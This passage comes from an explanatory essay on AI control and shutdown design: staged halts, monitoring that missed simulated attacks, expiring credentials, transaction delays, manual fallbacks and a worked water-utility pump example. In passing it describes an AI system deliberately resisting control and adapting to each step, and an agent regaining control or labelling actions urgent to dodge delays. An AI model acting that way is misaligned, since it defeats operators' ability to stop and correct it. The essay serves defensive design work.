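| Throttle | Act, but less often | One action may be enough to cause harm |
| Pause | Nothing, until somebody resumes it | Equipment may stay at its last settings |
| Withdraw permissions | Read data and give advice | Somebody else has to act |
| Isolate | Run without contact with other systems | Staff lose its advice as well |
| Terminate | Nothing | Restarting it may be slow, and its unfinished plans may be lost |

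Khan and colleagues also want operators to promise how fast and how reliably a halt will work. In their example, a medical agent that tries to open records without consent must stop within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. That allows one failure in a thousand, the same limit as for each safety device in Wolfgang's simplified warhead. Software is much easier to test, because an operator could run the necessary 3,000 trials in a simulation without destroying anything. However, the result would hold only for the situations in the simulation. Khan and colleagues have published a plan for testing their framework but no results.

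A fast halt is also useless if nothing triggers it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. OpenAI now requires its staff to pause flagged activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, which makes stopping the default. This is a good rule for a company's internal experiments, but for a power grid, a pause after 30 minutes of uncertainty might do more harm than the suspected fault.

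In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends matching the response to the kind of failure. For accidents, such as agents that drive one another into a runaway competition for resources, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that operators can reset quickly. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he recommends steps that people authorize one at a time, because the system may adapt to each step. The distinction makes sense, but an operator looking at a strange log entry may not know which kind of failure caused it.

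His last step is to shut down power supplies and other critical infrastructure, which he would accept only to prevent an even worse catastrophe. He argues that countries should therefore prepare their food, medicine and power supplies for such a shutdown. Officials are more likely to order a necessary stop if they know the harm will be manageable. Likewise, a supervisor at a single utility has less reason to hesitate if the utility has a good fallback.

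### Permissions that expire

An agent usually keeps running until someone decides to stop it, but expiring permissions require a decision to keep it running. The agent's credential works for a limited time, and a monitoring program renews it only if the agent still appears to be working properly. Without renewal, the agent loses its access even if the monitor has failed, the network is down or nobody is awake to intervene.

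The main choice is how long each permission lasts. Suppose one agent's permission lasts 60 minutes and comes up for renewal every 10, while another's lasts five minutes and comes up every minute. If renewal is refused, the first agent could keep acting for another 50 minutes and the second for only four. But if the renewal service breaks down for half an hour, the first agent carries on and the second loses access, even though it is working properly. Shorter permissions therefore stop a faulty agent sooner but also interrupt sound agents more often, which is the always/never conflict again.

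Expiry can cut off a service that many people need. In December 2018, an expired digital certificate in Ericsson's network software left millions of O2 customers in Britain without mobile data for most of a day. Letting an agent's permission expire is therefore a safe default only if something else can take over the agent's work. Operators can also reduce the danger by warning staff well before a permission expires and by not relying on one renewal service for every agent.

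Perez describes proposals for chip licenses, which would extend this to the processors themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made one in 2024. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that the think tank wants them made harder to get around. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in every such chip. A chip license might stop an agent that had stolen every credential it needed. But it is poorly suited to halting one faulty agent, because the same processors may serve thousands of other customers, including some who cannot tolerate an interruption.

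Perez would make government stop orders expire too. Regulators would get an emergency power over the companies that run models and carry agents' requests, and each order would lapse after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. Expiry would protect users from a stop that continues only because nobody has reviewed it, but it would also release a dangerous agent if officials missed their deadline.

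### Delays before an action becomes final

Expiry does not affect what an agent has already done. For some actions, Perez suggests a compulsory delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a storage service would keep deleted files recoverable, and a messaging service would hold a message before sending it. Unlike the undo systems that researchers have built, a delay does not require reversing an action, because the action has not yet taken effect.

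If an agent makes 20 payments of $500 each every hour and a fault makes all of them wrong, an operator who notices after six hours has lost $60,000. If the bank holds every payment for four hours, the operator can cancel the last $40,000 and loses only the first $20,000. The hold also delays every genuine payment by four hours.

A delay is useless if nobody reviews the queue, or if the agent fills it too quickly for anyone to keep up. It can also be dangerous, as when a hospital urgently needs blood, so Perez would limit delays to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait and allow exceptions. But a faulty agent may label everything urgent and so avoid the delay. Many physical actions also cannot wait. If a town needs water now, a pump command held for four hours is little help.

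Perez also recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them, and regularly testing whether staff can restore them. At the water utility in the opening example, a separate record of valve positions would have helped the operators even if the agent's log had been lost or wrong.

### A minimum service that runs without AI

The third design concerns the people who depend on the agent. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum level of service when their AI is off. A hospital would still have to sort patients by urgency, a bank to authorize payments and a utility to supply water. They would not have to match their normal performance, because that would often mean paying for two complete systems. Regulators in each sector would set the minimum, and would need their own plans for working without the systems they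 might order stopped.

He would also require makers of agent-controlled equipment to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop. That would be useful on a kitchen appliance or a warehouse robot, but riskier at a pumping station, where a stop that is safe for the pump might leave a neighborhood without water.

A minimum service costs money for staff, training and equipment that may sit idle for years. It can also fail when people need it, because if a widely used model goes offline, as happened in June 2026, every utility that depends on it may call the same few contractors at once. A plan that works for one utility would then fail for twenty, much as Waymo's remote staff could not help hundreds of cars that needed guidance at the same time. Regulators could test for this problem by asking several utilities to practice their plans on the same day.

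### A water utility's pumps, step by step

The following example, with invented numbers, combines these designs. An agent decides when a town's two pumps fill a storage tank, and saves the utility $300 a day by running them when electricity is cheap. At 6 a.m., the tank holds 3,000 cubic meters, including 1,000 reserved for fighting fires. A fault in the agent leaves both pumps off just as people wake up and start using 800 cubic meters an hour.

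If nobody acts, the water will fall to the fire reserve by 8:30 and run out at 9:45. An EU regulator's deadline of up to 15 working days is too long to help, so the utility needs its own plan.

| Step | Trigger | What still works | Responsible person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The tank is 300 cubic meters below the agent's forecast | The agent may change one pump setting every 15 minutes | Duty operator, though a monitoring program acts first | 15 minutes |
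| Pause | Nobody has cleared the alarm | The pumps keep their last settings, and the agent's new commands wait | Duty operator | 30 minutes |
| Withdraw permissions | The pause runs out, or the agent's credential expires | A simple controller keeps the tank between set levels, and the agent can only advise | Shift supervisor | 24 hours |
| Isolate | The fault is still unexplained, or the agent tries to regain control | The controller runs the pumps, and staff check the tank and cancel the agent's open orders | Shift supervisor, with a security specialist | 3 days |
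| Terminate | Staff cannot correct the fault | The controller and staff run the pumps, and staff keep the agent's logs | Operations manager | None, but the manager must approve a restart |

At any step, the responsible person can skip to a later one. When a time limit runs out, the utility's software moves to the next step, so an absent operator cannot delay the process.

The agent had forecast that the water level would rise, because two working pumps would have added 1,200 cubic meters an hour. The gap between the forecast and actual volumes therefore reaches 300 cubic meters after 15 minutes, and the alarm sounds at 6:15. If nobody responds, the pause begins at 6:30 and the agent loses its permissions at 7:00. By then, the tank holds 2,200 cubic meters. The controller starts both pumps, and the tank gains 400 cubic meters an hour even at the morning peak.

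The pause is the most dangerous step, although it sounds the most cautious. It keeps the pumps at their last settings, which in this case means off. With a pause of three hours instead of 30 minutes, the town would have used 800 of the 1,000 cubic meters in its fire reserve before the controller took over.

After the takeover, the town has its normal water supply and the utility pays $300 a day more for electricity, so it is sensible to act on weak evidence. If a missed fault would cost the town $50,000, withdrawing the agent's permissions for a day is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above 0.6%. If the utility had no controller to take over, stopping the agent could cause the shortage the operator wanted to prevent, and such a weak suspicion would not justify it.

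The first four time limits rely on software, and the first alarm relies on a forecast. The software or the forecast could fail, so the utility also fits a float switch that turns on the pumps when the water drops to 1,500 cubic meters, whatever the agent or anyone else has commanded. On this morning, the switch would turn them on at about 7:52, well before the water reached the fire reserve.

The float switch is the part of the design most like a weak link. Heat melts the capacitor that would otherwise allow a detonation, and falling water lowers the float that turns on the pumps. In both cases, the danger causes the response without a message, a forecast or a decision. The float is easier to test, because staff can move it with a stick every month, while testing a weak link destroys it.

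But a weak link makes a weapon safe by disabling a function, whereas the float switch has to keep a function running. It needs electricity, a working pump and an intact pipe. A power cut would disable both the switch and the controller, so the utility would also need a generator, with fuel and somebody to maintain it. The switch also does not cancel actions the agent has already set in motion, such as an order for the wrong treatment chemical.

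Running the pumps is not always safe either. If a main has burst, the float switch will keep the pumps sending water into the street, and if the source is contaminated, they will keep sending contaminated water to people's homes. The utility can add sensors for both, but each sensor covers only a danger that somebody anticipated. A melted weak link prevents a nuclear detonation regardless of what started the fire, whereas a person at the utility may still have to override the float switch and turn off the pumps.
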